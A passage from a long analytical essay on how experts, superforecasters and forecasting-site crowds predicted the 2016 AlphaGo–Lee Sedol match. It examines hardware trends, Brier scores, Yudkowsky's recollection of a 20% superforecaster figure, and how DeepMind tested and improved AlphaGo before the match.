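However, the test left out one way hardware could help. Tian (2016), who developed Facebook's Go program DarkForest, points out in *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* that DeepMind used a policy network with 192 filters (pattern detectors) per layer because a 384-filter network, though better at predicting moves, was too slow. Tian thought AlphaGo would certainly have been stronger with faster or more GPUs.

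None of this explains how much AlphaGo had improved by March. Its published rating rose by almost 600 points with roughly the same computing power, and Tian believed most of the gain came from a better value network. AlphaGo Zero, which won every game against the March version in 2017, ran on a single machine.

Simple trend lines did better at predicting AI performance on Atari video games. In spring 2016 Brundage forecast that the best median score across several dozen games would reach 190–250% of the human level by the end of the year. When he checked the forecast in January 2017, two new DeepMind results fell near the bottom and the top of that range. This was a modest success, since the range was wide and the forecast covered only about eight months.

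### The narrow human range

Apart from his projection, Brundage observed that hardware alone had moved AlphaGo from a rating of about 2200, amateur strength, to over 3000, professional strength. He suggested that humans "occupy a fairly small band" among the possible levels of skill, so a program could cross it quickly. He wrote that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, the same algorithm might have gone from amateur to superhuman in a single step.

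Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* claims that even a lifetime of training would not enable Fan to beat a player like Lee. Most professionals likewise saw the gap between them as one that few people ever close. It is about 600 points on the rating scale, but AlphaGo had gained about 940 points by going from one GPU to 176. A reviewer could therefore correctly judge that AlphaGo was only a little stronger than Fan but wrongly conclude that it had a long way to go.

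The band is narrow only near the top, however. The *Nature* paper uses 230 points for each amateur dan, so 940 points is about four ranks. That is a small part of the human range, which Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, lists as 30 kyu up to 7 amateur dan, with the professional grades above. She estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman strength, starting some time before 1987 and ending when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in May 2017. The starting date is uncertain because programs rarely played in human tournaments in the early years. But Zen reached only 1 dan in 2009, so programs must have spent more than twenty of those years below amateur dan level, then about eight more passing the remaining human players.

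The narrow band also takes longer to cross if nobody spends more money. If computing power doubles every two years, a 176-fold increase takes about fifteen years, but Google could buy the equivalent at once. An outsider who knew how narrow the band was would still have had to consider whether anyone was willing to pay to cross it.

Brundage saw the same pattern in Atari games. The best systems were roughly comparable to people for only a short period, around 2014 and 2015. By March 2016 their median score was well over 100% of the human level and their mean score was around 600%. But a program that scores six times as many points in a video game is not necessarily six times as skilful, and a few games with huge scores can push the mean much higher. The Go ratings are better evidence because they are based on wins and losses.

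### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

In January 2016 Diamond described AlphaGo's win over Fan as a "large, sudden jump in strength". Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought such a win at least a decade away, and Tian put earlier expectations at 10 to 30 years. Scientific American headed its account "Coming Out of Nowhere". Brundage agreed the achievement was impressive but thought it less sudden than it looked, because AlphaGo had much more hardware, data and staff than its rivals.

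His hardware evidence is that AlphaGo with a single GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. He found no rival program that used more than about 36 CPUs, and knew of only one, Facebook's, that definitely used GPUs. A graph of programs' strength by year doesn't show such differences. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* warns that its points include both a 2014 event in which programs ran on two-core laptops and AlphaGo's match against Fan on well over a thousand processors.

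DeepMind also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook had one or two people working on Go. According to Tian, who was on the Facebook side, AlphaGo's team had worked for 18 months, and at least four or five of its twenty members had years of experience in computer Go. Tian had no such experience, and his project had run for eight or nine months, including three or four months of concentrated work.

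Brundage adds that other programs were improving quickly again before DeepMind's announcement. The strongest version of DarkForest had gained two or three dan within a few months and held a solid 5-dan rank on KGS. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range there in January 2016. Both programs had adopted neural networks.

Some of this is convincing, but hardware explains less than Brundage implies. In the *Nature* paper's ratings, even the one-GPU version was about 270 points above Crazy Stone, enough to win more than four games in five. The version that beat Fan in October was about 1,200 points above Crazy Stone. When Brundage compared Atari systems in 2017, he counted one GPU as five CPUs. By that measure, the October version had nearly 60 times the computing power of a 36-CPU program. At 246 points for each tenfold increase, the extra hardware accounts for about 430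 of the 1,200 points. If a GPU is worth 50 CPUs, hardware accounts for about 600, or half the gap.

DarkForest is a useful check on projections from hardware because its largest version ran on 64 GPUs, eight times as many as single-machine AlphaGo. However, it had only 8 CPUs to AlphaGo's 48. According to Tian, single-machine AlphaGo was at professional level, and without its value network it would have played like a top amateur of 7 or 8 dan. His copy of DeepMind's ratings shows that the value network added 474 points, nearly twice the gain from going from 8 GPUs to 176.

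The distributed version of AlphaGo won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, so Scientific American understated the gain when it wrote that the extra machines improved AlphaGo only marginally. The magazine credited self-play with making the difference. Tian thought reinforcement learning mattered less than people imagined and served mainly to produce good training examples for the value network. DeepMind needed 30 million self-play games to train that network, and a small team could hardly have afforded the computing, so the network's 474 points also depended partly on hardware. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, noted that the effects of hardware and algorithms were also hard to separate in deep learning generally, where progress came from algorithms that happened to suit graphics chips.

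The other programs are the best guide to where computer Go would have been without DeepMind. In March 2016, the month of the match, DarkForest came second to Zen in a computer Go tournament in Japan, and by Tian's account it was still three stones behind the veteran professional Kobayashi Koichi. In June Zen beat a 6-dan professional with a two-stone handicap, a first for a commercial program. *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, a thread on Life in 19x19, reports the game and sets aside AlphaGo as "DeepMind's helicopter airlift onto the summit of the Go AI mountain". At one stone a year, the other programs would have drawn level with top professionals around 2018 or 2019. That makes AlphaGo two or three years early, close to Brundage's guess that it was "a few years ahead of schedule".

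Brundage's adjustments explain much of this lead, but a forecaster in 2014 could have used them only by predicting that a rich company would take up Go. Alex Champandard, a specialist in game AI, recalled a meeting of experts about a year before the match where most agreed that a concerted effort by Google or others could speed up progress, though they gave no date. By the end of January 2016, Google's effort was public, and a ten-year forecast that had not allowed for it was out of date.

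## Forecasting sites and the disputed 20 per cent figure

Most of the Go players and programmers who picked a winner picked Lee, but the users of two public forecasting websites made AlphaGo the favourite. On Good Judgment Open, the participants' combined forecast on 8 March, the day before the first game, was reportedly a 65% chance of an AlphaGo win. The figure on Metaculus was 64%. Both figures had changed little since early February.

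### How the Fan Hui result moved Metaculus

Metaculus opened a question about Go, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015), on 22 December, before the public knew about the match in London. By the time it closed on 1 March, 131 people had given forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the crowd put the chance of an AI win at 30% before it learned of Fan's defeat and 90% afterwards, raising the odds about 21-fold.

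The crowd's score on Metaculus fits this account. The site averages a crowd's score over the life of a question, so that a steady forecast of 50% scores 0, a steady 90% scores 85 and a steady 30% scores −74. The crowd scored −4.4 on this question. Five weeks at 30% followed by five weeks at 90% would have scored about +5.5.

Astral Codex Ten says the forecast stopped short of 100% because some people doubted that the match with Fan was official enough to count. The post dates that match to 2016, but AlphaGo won it in October 2015, and the question asked about 2016. So the program still had to beat a professional that year, and its best chance was the match with Lee. If winning a single game against him was enough, the 90% forecast is consistent with the 64% forecast for winning the whole match.

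Even the 30% forecast was fairly bold, because it covered a single year. If the chance had stayed at 30% every year, a program would have had an even chance of beating a professional within about two years. Many experts at the time were predicting it would take a decade.

### The crowd and the betting before the match

Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) opened on 2 February and drew 571 forecasters, three times as many as a typical older question on the site. They made 1,224 forecasts, an average of about one revision each.

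The page now shows a crowd forecast of 98% for AlphaGo, the last figure before the question closed at 01:00 UTC on 12 March. That was three hours before the third game, based on the 04:00 GMT start time given in the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016). AlphaGo was then leading 2–0 and needed one more win, but the figure could easily be mistaken for a pre-match forecast. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* deals with the same problem by taking each forecast from earlier in the period when the question was open, since final figures tend to reach 1% or 99% once the answer is obvious.

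There was little betting. Shortly before the first game, a member of Life in 19x19 called longshanks reported that BitBet, a Bitcoin betting site, was offering evens, which implies a 50% chance for each side. longshanks thought this was very good value for anyone backing Lee. Another member, Solomon, replied that a winner might never be paid, as BitBet had bad reviews and seemed to have suspended payouts after an attack. This risk was the same for both sides of the bet, so it needn't have moved the price towards either player, but it must have kept many people from betting. On 8 March Uberdude offered other members a £10 bet on Lee, also at evens.

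CutFirstThinkLater had expected gamblers to overrate Lee, as he thought Go players did. He changed his mind after visiting BitBet, where many people seemed to know nothing about Go and to be trusting Google. Some users of the forecasting sites may have reasoned the same way. Trusting Google was a crude argument, but it led to a better prediction for this match than closely studying the October games, which had led most of the forum's voters to pick Lee.

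### After two losses

After Lee lost the first two games, 73 forecasters answered the Metaculus question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* They put the chance at 25%, with a spread from 10% to 59%. If the games were independent and his chance was the same in each, that means about a 9% chance per game, including the fourth, which he won.

Lee's win does not prove that the 25% forecast was too low, but other ways of estimating his chances gave much higher figures. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple method, starts by treating every possible chance of winning as equally likely. After two losses and no wins, it gives Lee a 3/4 chance of losing the next game, then 4/5 and 5/6 if he keeps losing. Multiplying these gives a 1/2 chance that he loses all three, and so a 1/2 chance that he wins at least one. The rating that DeepMind later gave the March version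 implies about 53%, but that rating takes account of the game he won.

Whether 25% was an overreaction to the first two games depends on what a forecaster believed before the match. A forecaster might have thought there was a 64% chance that AlphaGo would win nine games in ten against Lee, and a 36% chance that Lee would win nine in ten. AlphaGo's two wins would then have nearly ruled out the second possibility, leaving Lee a 28% chance of winning at least one of the last three games. Another forecaster might have thought that AlphaGo had about a 58% chance of winning each game, which also gives it a 64% chance of winning the match. For that forecaster, Lee's chance of winning at least one of the last three games would still have been 81%. Metaculus users seem to have been much closer to the first view, and their mistake was probably to assume that if AlphaGo was stronger than Lee, it was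 much stronger.

The crowd on Good Judgment Open was less extreme. Its final forecast was a 2% chance that Lee would win three games in a row, which corresponds to 27% a game if the games were independent. Uncertainty about AlphaGo's strength makes the games correlated, which would bring the two crowds' figures closer together.

### Two superforecasters who picked Lee

At least two of the site's superforecasters disagreed with its crowd and gave AlphaGo a chance of 10% or less. Good Judgment uses that term for people whose past forecasts ranked among the most accurate in its tournaments.

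The first, who posted as Jean-Pierre, started at 10% and went down to 5%. On Good Judgment Open, he compared Lee to the world chess champion, Magnus Carlsen, and Fan to an ordinary International Master, the title below grandmaster. He thought Fan would be very lucky to win one even game in ten against Lee, yet Fan had won two games against AlphaGo without seeming to take the match seriously. He relied heavily on Myungwan Kim's review of the October games, and on Kim's opinion that the program would stop improving if it played mostly against itself. Like Schaeffer, Jean-Pierre used the history of chess, where by his count programs took nine years to go from first beating an International Master to beating Kasparov.

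He was forecasting about 50 questions at the time and ranked this one among the five he was surest of. He started closer to 1% for AlphaGo and raised this to 5% because the program had had time to improve. He also gave Lee a 65–75% chance of winning 5–0. If the games were independent, AlphaGo's chance of winning the match would then be less than 0.5%, so nearly all of the 5% must have come from the possibility that AlphaGo was much stronger than it had looked, which he thought very unlikely.

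Another user argued that DeepMind's behaviour should have changed Jean-Pierre's mind. If the company had only a 5% chance, the user asked, why did it offer a million dollars and arrange the match for March, when it could have kept improving the program until April or May? The user thought the figure should be at least 25%. Jean-Pierre replied that he didn't want to read too much into DeepMind's actions.

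To go from 5% to 25%, he would have had to multiply the odds by about six. That would be justified only if DeepMind was six times as likely to issue this challenge when it could win as when it couldn't. It's hard to say whether it was, because losing narrowly to Lee would also have been good publicity. But a smaller adjustment was surely reasonable, and he made none.

The second superforecaster gave AlphaGo an 8% chance and told Good Judgment Open users that he had spent 45 to 75 minutes on the question. A user called WJK asked whether he would bet on Lee at 3:2, risking three dollars to win two, which should be profitable for anyone who gives AlphaGo less than a 40% chance. The superforecaster agreed that the bet would be a "no-brainer" given his forecast, but said he wouldn't make it. He also wrote that the site was technically a game and that part of his 8% was "playing the game", so his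 real estimate may have been higher.

He knew that most users disagreed with him, but he said the consensus had been wrong before and listed several questions as examples, including one where he had been wrong too. Many others took the consensus more seriously, including the user who had calculated AlphaGo's chances from ratings and then moved towards the crowd's forecast.

### Yudkowsky's 20 per cent

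These low forecasts mattered again in September 2021, when Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky held a long online discussion about how suddenly AI might become very powerful. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected fairly smooth progress that people could mostly predict from trends. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected some trends to break without warning and used AlphaGo as one of his main examples. Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, pressed both for testable predictions.

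Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the jump. He estimated that programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980, and that the October version of AlphaGo was only four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012. Yudkowsky answered that people can always find a trend line afterwards. He didn't remember anyone in the field announcing a year in advance that programs were about to beat professionals, and he asked whether Christiano had predicted it. He admitted that he couldn't have picked out Go in 2015 either.

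Cotra then asked where he would disagree with superforecasters. Yudkowsky said they had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee, and that he "didn't disagree with that at the time". In the last days before the match, he became nervous and suggested that a friend buy out of a bet. He said he still did not expect AlphaGo to win, but had begun to feel incompetent and to doubt that the superforecasters knew more than he did. He later said that superforecasters "did already suck once", and that he had bet with them and then updated.

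A reader of the published transcript disputed this, citing the 65% on Good Judgment Open and the 64% on Metaculus. The reader argued that if the superforecasters had been right about AlphaGo and Yudkowsky wrong, people should trust them a little more and him a little less. Yudkowsky replied that anyone could forecast on those sites, and that he remembered a figure of around 20% for superforecasters in particular. He gave Jean-Pierre's comment as an example, but warned that his memory of having read it in 2016 might be false. He said he would be surprised to have remembered it so badly, because he had bet his own money and advised others to bet. The reader accepted that he might have meant a smaller group, but pointed out that more than 80% of Metaculus forecasters had gone above 20%.

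The records show that the crowds on the forecasting sites did not give AlphaGo a 20% chance. Some superforecasters did give it 20% or less, so Yudkowsky's memory has a basis. But no public figure separates the superforecasters from everyone else, so his claim about them as a group could be true or false. It is compatible with the crowd's average of 65%. If 50 of the 571 forecasters were superforecasters who averaged 20%, the others would have needed to average only 69%.

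The two surviving examples are a poor sample of superforecasters. We know their reasoning in such detail mainly because WJK asked them why their forecasts were so far below the crowd's. A superforecaster who had entered 65% would have had no such gap to explain. Both exchanges also seem to date from early February, so either forecaster could have changed his mind before the match.

Another commenter suggested that Yudkowsky might have been thinking of the older Metaculus question, where the crowd was at 30% before the announcement. This probably isn't the source of his figure, since he had been talking about the weeks before the Seoul match, but the older question supports his argument better than the disputed one. According to Christiano and colleagues, he had already said that most of his surprise came from learning that AlphaGo had beaten Fan, and relatively little from its win over Lee.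 The news about Fan also surprised the Metaculus crowd. However, the question covered only 2016, so a forecaster could have given 30% while expecting the breakthrough in 2017.

### What the Brier score says about 65%, 20% and 10%

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. AlphaGo won, so a forecast that gave it a 65% chance scores (1 − 0.65)², or about 0.12.

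| Chance given to AlphaGo | Score, since AlphaGo won | Score if Lee had won |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.003 |

The crowd's score of 0.12 is good but ordinary. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives an average of 0.126 for Metaculus across many questions, counting forecasts from the whole life of each question. When Brundage scored a set of his own AI forecasts, he got 0.22 and called it "slightly better than chance but not great". A single 20% forecast for an event that then happens scores far worse than any of these, and a forecaster would need a long run of good forecasts to make up for it.

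Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome encourages honest forecasts. If the true chance is *q* and a forecaster states *r*, the average score is (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can change only the first term, which is smallest when *r* equals *q*. Good Judgment Open ranks its users by how far their score beats the crowd's, and subtracting the crowd's score doesn't change which forecast has the best average. But to top the ranking, a user has to beat the crowd by a wide margin, which requires disagreeing with it. This may be what the superforecaster at 8% meant by playing the game.

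The ranking also gives a rough check on the reported 65%. The five best users beat the crowd by 0.33 to 0.34. Good Judgment's usual method adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the scores in the table. On that scale, someone who always forecast 100% would beat a crowd that always forecast 59% by 0.34. So the crowd was probably a little below 65% for much of February, which fits the 55% one user quoted.

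Late changes made little difference to these scores, because the site averages over the whole period. A user who stayed at 8% until the first game ended, then switched to 98%, would still have scored about 0.79 on the scale in the table.

AlphaGo's win is moderate evidence that the crowd forecast better than the superforecasters who doubted it. The win was 3.25 times as likely under a 65% forecast as under a 20% one. Someone who trusted both forecasts equally before the match should afterwards have put about 76% on the 65% forecast being the better one. If the lower forecast had been 10%, that figure would be 87%. A 20% forecast could still have been correct, since an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five.

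A single match can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because calibration means that, over many forecasts, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. If one person forecast 65% on each of a series of separate questions, another forecast 20%, and one of those probabilities was exactly right, it would take around seven questions, on average, for the results to favour the right one by 20 to 1.

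Superforecasters have a much longer record on other subjects. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives the average person a score of 0, crowds 25 and professional superforecasters 35. The scores are approximate and some are guesses, according to the post. If the scores are about right, superforecasters do better than crowds over many questions, but by a small enough margin that they will often do worse on a single one.

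## What DeepMind knew and how AlphaGo changed after October

The superforecasters who gave AlphaGo 10% or less and the crowd that gave it 65% all had to guess how much it had improved since October. DeepMind's developers could measure the improvement by playing the new version against the old one as often as they liked. The results gave them confidence, but they knew that such games could be misleading. Their public statements were much more modest than their test results.

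### What the developers said before the match

David Silver made the most confident public statement on 27 January, the day DeepMind announced the challenge. In interviews that Scientific American reprinted, he said he hadn't put any money on AlphaGo, but the team had a lot of reputation at stake and would be "very disappointed if we lose". Hassabis was vaguer in the same article, saying AlphaGo would "hopefully, eventually" go beyond the best humans.

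Aja Huang also wrote to a mailing list for Go programmers that day. Huang said the match would show whether there was finally a program "stronger than any human", and apologised for slow replies because he was busy preparing AlphaGo for it. Readers could conclude from this that the version Lee would face wasn't finished. One reader asked when the team would gain another 400 Elo points, roughly the gap between Lee's rating and the October version's.

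Hassabis's own estimate was 50:50. The figure appeared in DeepMind's notes for the press conference on 22 February, and he repeated it on 10 March, the morning after AlphaGo won the first game. Byford's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future* quotes him as saying that the team had been telling people the match was 50-50 and that this was "still probably right".

Taken literally, the two statements conflict. If the players were equal, AlphaGo's win in the first game would have raised its chance of winning the match from 50% to 69%. For the chance to be 50% after that win, it must have been about 29% before. Hassabis was probably either being polite to Lee or saying only that the match was still open. He also started to say that AlphaGo was further along than the team had expected, then corrected himself to "as far as we'd hoped".

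The most useful statement came from DeepMind's engineers, who, according to CNRS News, said that the October version would have lost to Lee but the current one was much more powerful. Saying that the October version would have lost did not help their publicity, since the *Nature* paper had claimed more for it.

### Testing one version against another

DeepMind compared two versions of AlphaGo by playing them against each other and counting the wins. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team did this when adjusting the program's settings. At first the team played 1,000 games for each value of a setting, with five seconds a move. Each game took about 20 minutes, and the 1,000 games took 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs.

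With a thousand games, the team could measure a win rate to within about three percentage points and so detect a gain of roughly 20 Elo points overnight. Outsiders had only the ten games against Fan Hui, so their estimates had a much wider margin of error.

These figures also imply that about 50 games ran at once on around eight GPUs each, so the copies playing them were much smaller than the 176-GPU version that beat Fan. Hassabis told Byford that AlphaGo needed little hardware to play a match but a lot to train and run tournaments between versions, and that the team could not have done this in the time it had without Google's resources. Projections based on the hardware AlphaGo used in a match therefore missed much of the computing that made it stronger.

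The team also tested versions with handicaps. Okun reported from a DeepMind event in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017 that, according to Silver, the March version could give the October version three stones. Three stones is about 690 points at the *Nature* paper's 230 points per amateur dan, not far from the gain of almost 600 in the published ratings. It is also more than the two-stone gap between Fan and Lee in Tilley's comparison. Silver described handicap games in a lecture later in March 2016, so the team may well have had the results before it went to Seoul.

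If so, 50:50 was a very cautious estimate. After the match, Chris Maddison, a University of Toronto doctoral student who had worked on AlphaGo, explained the caution in the university's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. He said that internal tests had given the team confidence, but that the true test was an opponent of Lee's calibre. The games against Fan had measured AlphaGo's strength on a human scale in October, and nothing had done so since. Maddison said the team felt relief and excitement after the first win, and that no one had expected AlphaGo to improve as much as it did.

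### Why games between versions can mislead

Games between versions of AlphaGo could raise its internal rating without exposing a weakness that every version shared. Silver reportedly distrusted the rating of about 4500 for a similar reason. If a strong human could win one game in five by steering it into a kind of fight that every version misread, AlphaGo could never win more than 80% of its games against that person. In games between versions, neither side would deliberately aim for such a fight, and both would misread one if it happened. The newer version could keep beating the older one for other reasons, and its rating would keep rising.

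Lee's move 78 in the fourth game shows how such a gap can go unnoticed in testing. Maddison told the University of Toronto that AlphaGo had put the chance of anyone playing it at one in ten thousand. The search spends little effort on moves to which the policy network gives such low probabilities, and other versions with similar networks would hardly ever play them. DeepMind could therefore have run thousands of test games without seeing a comparable move. The search can sometimes find such moves, though. In a post for Google Korea after the match, Hassabis gave the same figure for AlphaGo's own move 37 in the second game.

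Handicap games also give a slightly stronger opponent plenty of opportunities to catch up, because a program that starts three stones ahead is already winning and AlphaGo tends to play safe when it is ahead. Okun reports that professionals in Wuzhen suggested this explanation, and Silver warned that the stones did not convert directly into human handicaps.

The developers knew of at least one serious fault. The documentary *AlphaGo*, which premiered in 2017, shows the team worrying about a bug that could send the program's decisions out of control. According to Crosbie's report on the film, the match was only days away and it was too late to fix the bug. On 8 March, Hassabis spoke only of finding out whether there was "any weakness we don't know about", Korea JoongAng Daily reported.

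The bug may have caused AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game, but Maddison said it was difficult to tell which weakness was responsible. yoyoma's *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* summarises a DeepMind talk at a computer-games conference later in 2016, where the speaker said the then-current version played correctly after move 78. The team had mostly just trained it more.

If a fault like this lost AlphaGo one game in five on average and the program won all the others, it would still have a 94% chance of winning a five-game match. For that chance to fall to 50%, the fault would have to lose it half its games. So if Hassabis was serious about his estimate, he must have based it mainly on doubt about the test results as a whole.

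### What changed between London and Seoul

DeepMind kept AlphaGo's basic design of two networks and a tree search. Silver and colleagues list changes to the networks and the hardware in the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Chen and colleagues describe how the team tuned the search and the use of time.

| Change by March 2016 | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Value network trained on fast games by AlphaGo itself, in several rounds | No separate figure; Tian credited a better value network with most of the total gain |
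| Larger policy and value networks, trained for longer | No separate figure |
| 48 TPUs instead of 176 GPUs | "A large margin", with no figure |
| Automatic tuning of the search settings | 94 and 103 points in two rounds |
| A formula for dividing up the two hours | About 119 points better than 30 seconds for every move |

The change to the value network's training games probably mattered most. The October version was trained on games that the policy network played against itself without search, at about amateur 3-dan level, so it learned to predict who would win a position if players of that strength finished the game. If a group of stones can live only through one precise sequence, and such players miss it half the time, the network gives the group an even chance of living, although a professional would save it every time.

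For the March version, AlphaGo played the training games itself, searching for a fraction of a second before each move. Because better players finished the games, the results were closer to the true value of each position. The improved value network made AlphaGo stronger, which in turn produced better training games, and the team repeated this cycle several times. Chen and colleagues found that tuning the fast players alone added 300, 285, 145 and 129 points in four versions, though they don't say which of these versions came before the match.

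This loop did not need games by players of Lee's standard, which Zhou had thought essential, because each round's games came from a stronger player than the previous round's.

The March networks were also larger, with 256 filters in each layer compared with 192 in the October policy network, so each position took almost 80% more arithmetic. Google's TPUs made this practical. DeepMind's chart from 2017 puts the power rating of the March hardware at about 10,000 watts, compared with over 40,000 for the October version. Hassabis had said that the two matches used roughly the same computing power, which is hard to reconcile with the "large margin" that Chen and colleagues attribute to the new chips. Perhaps he meant the number of operations, which the TPUs carried out more efficiently. Without a figure for this step, nobody outside DeepMind can tell exactly how much of the gain came from hardware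 and how much from better training.

The search had several settings, such as how widely to explore and how much to trust the value network compared with the play-outs. Testing five values for each of six settings, even one setting at a time, would have taken more than eight days. The team switched to Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next combination to try. It needed only 50 games per combination. It found values very different from those the team had chosen by hand, partly because the best value of one setting depended on the others. As the program developed, the tuning gave more and more weight to the value network, an adjustment Kierulf had suggested DeepMind might make.

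With the time formula, AlphaGo thought longest around move 150. It won 66.5% of games against a copy that spent 30 seconds on every move. The copy would use only about an hour in a 240-move game, half its allowance, so some of the gain may come from thinking for longer. At the start of their paper, Chen and colleagues also give 66.5% as the result of tuning the version that went to Seoul, which seems to be the same result.

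If the three measured gains all came after October and add up, they total about 316 points, less than a quarter of the roughly 1,360 points between the October rating and the internal figure of 4500. The rest must have come mainly from the networks, their training and the hardware. DeepMind needed about six weeks on 50 GPUs to train the October networks, so five months was enough time for three complete rounds, even one after another. An outsider could have estimated the number of rounds from the training details in the *Nature* paper, but not how many points each would add.

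### The challenge as evidence

The million-dollar prize is weak evidence that DeepMind expected to win, because Google would pay it either way, to Lee or to charity. Several forecasters, however, doubted that Google would risk the money without a good chance of winning.

The choice of opponent and date is better evidence of what DeepMind knew. DeepMind played Fan in private and announced the result only after winning, but it announced the match with Lee in advance and streamed every game, so it could not have hidden a loss. It could have challenged a weaker professional first or waited until the autumn. Kierulf and Lee Changho both noticed this, though Lee Changho still picked Lee Sedol to win.

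DeepMind had other reasons to make the offer, however. It settled on the match by January, while Huang was still preparing the program, so the decision reflected the progress the team expected as well as any it had measured. Publicity was another. The questions Google DeepMind prepared for its February press conference included a suggestion that Google would be the winner whatever the result, and a question about whether it would challenge Lee again if AlphaGo lost.

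The developers' statements were probably more informative than the offer. A forecaster who initially gave AlphaGo a 5% chance of winning and then gave equal weight to DeepMind's 50% would have ended at 27.5%. Equal weight seems reasonable because the developers had better data but also a match to promote.

Kirby, who posted in the same forum thread as Tilley, knew of the 50:50 estimate and Silver's remark about disappointment, and took them to mean that DeepMind expected to win. He had heard from professionals that AlphaGo would be a "scary" opponent for Lee in two years. So he spread the 480 points he counted between Fan and Lee evenly over that time, and estimated that AlphaGo had gained about 100 points since October. He admitted that this involved a lot of assumptions and that AlphaGo might already be number one in the world.

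Kirby argued that since both sides were confident, at least one was underestimating the other. He thought that many professionals did not understand how AlphaGo worked, and that DeepMind might not appreciate how much stronger Lee was than an ordinary professional. He decided he would bet on Lee, in small part because Silver had mispronounced Lee's name in a video. Kirby acknowledged that he might be reading too much into this.

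## Why most of the forecasts failed and some did not

Kirby had several good reasons to favour AlphaGo but still decided to bet on Lee. Many others did much the same, so an explanation of why most forecasts failed has to cover people who knew the program would improve as well as those who ignored the possibility.

### The forecasts side by side

Risto Miikkulainen, an AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, leaned towards AlphaGo. A few days before the match, he said in UT Austin's *A.I. Expert Weighs in on Historic Computer vs. Human Contest* (2016) that he would have bet on Lee if AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui had been close, but "it wasn't."

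At the end of January, the forum member pookpooi extrapolated AlphaGo's progress in the Life in 19x19 thread, calling it a guess for fun. From a remark by Hassabis's Go teacher, he put AlphaGo at about British 3 dan in February 2015, and he placed the October version at 9 dan on the same scale. At that rate, it would reach about 13 dan by March, enough to beat Lee 5–0. If progress had nearly stopped, he guessed that AlphaGo would be 11 dan and win 3–2.

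The table runs roughly from those surest of Lee to those surest of AlphaGo.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Main evidence | View of improvement since October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Sedol | 22 February | Lee wins 5–0 or 4–1 | October games | Too little time for much |
| Zhou Zhihua | Before the match, printed 9 March | Lee wins 5–0 or 4–1 | Theory of self-play | Would stall |
| Jean-Pierre, superforecaster | Early February | AlphaGo 5% | Kim's review, chess | Raised his figure from about 1% |
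| Second superforecaster | Early February | AlphaGo 8% | News reports | Unknown |
| Myungwan Kim | 1 February | Lee wins | October games | AlphaGo would need a lot of it |
| Ke Jie | 29 January | Lee wins | October games | "Scary", but not enough by March |
| Jonathan Schaeffer | 27 January | Lee wins | Chess and draughts | Could catch up in a year or two |
| Good Judgment Open user | February | AlphaGo 10%, raised to 25% | Elo ratings, then the crowd | Added 5 percentage points |
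| Anders Kierulf | Before the match | Lee wins but loses one or two games | Reviews of the October games | Expected a much stronger program |
| Life in 19x19 poll | From 28 January | 80 of 113 votes for Lee | Mixed | Mixed |
| Yoo Changhyuk | 22 February | Lee wins easily if AlphaGo is unchanged | October games | Said he could not know |
| Hajin Lee | 27 January | Even | What she had heard about AlphaGo | Not mentioned |
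| Demis Hassabis | 22 February | Even | Internal tests | Had measured it |
| Risto Miikkulainen | Early March | Would not back Lee | The 5–0 score | Not part of his reason |
| Forecasting-site crowds | 8 March | AlphaGo 64–65% | Mixed | Mixed |
| Cheng Jingde | Described after game one | Lee probably loses | AlphaGo's ability to learn | Would be fast |
| Miles Brundage | 8 March | AlphaGo has a very good chance | Hardware trend, DeepMind's confidence | Expected significant gains |
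| pookpooi | Late January | AlphaGo wins 5–0 | Rank gains during 2015 | Would continue |

### Most of them had thought about improvement

In mid-February, before the match, Hassabis told a science conference in Washington that most Go players gave AlphaGo less than a 5% chance of winning, and that "what they don't realize is how much our system has improved", according to GeekWire. Maddison told the University of Toronto that professionals had estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning each game at 5 to 10%, which implies less than 1% for the match. He added that AlphaGo had not stopped playing since October.

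This explanation fits Chou Chun-hsun and Chang Hao, who compared only the October program with top players. It also fits the original 10% estimate from the ratings. But Lee Sedol, Ke Jie, Schaeffer, Kierulf, Zhou and Jean-Pierre all knew that AlphaGo would change before March, and they underestimated how much it would improve. Jean-Pierre was guided by the slow progress of chess programs, and Zhou by his theory that self-play would stall.

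One forum member, seigenblues, gave a better argument for a small gain. Go programs had improved in large jumps with long plateaus between them, and AlphaGo had just made a very large jump, which was a reason to expect a plateau over the next few months rather than steady progress. The argument was reasonable, but earlier plateaus had come when programmers were short of new ideas. In January 2016 DeepMind had only just combined its two networks with a search, and Kierulf could list half a dozen obvious things it had not yet tried.

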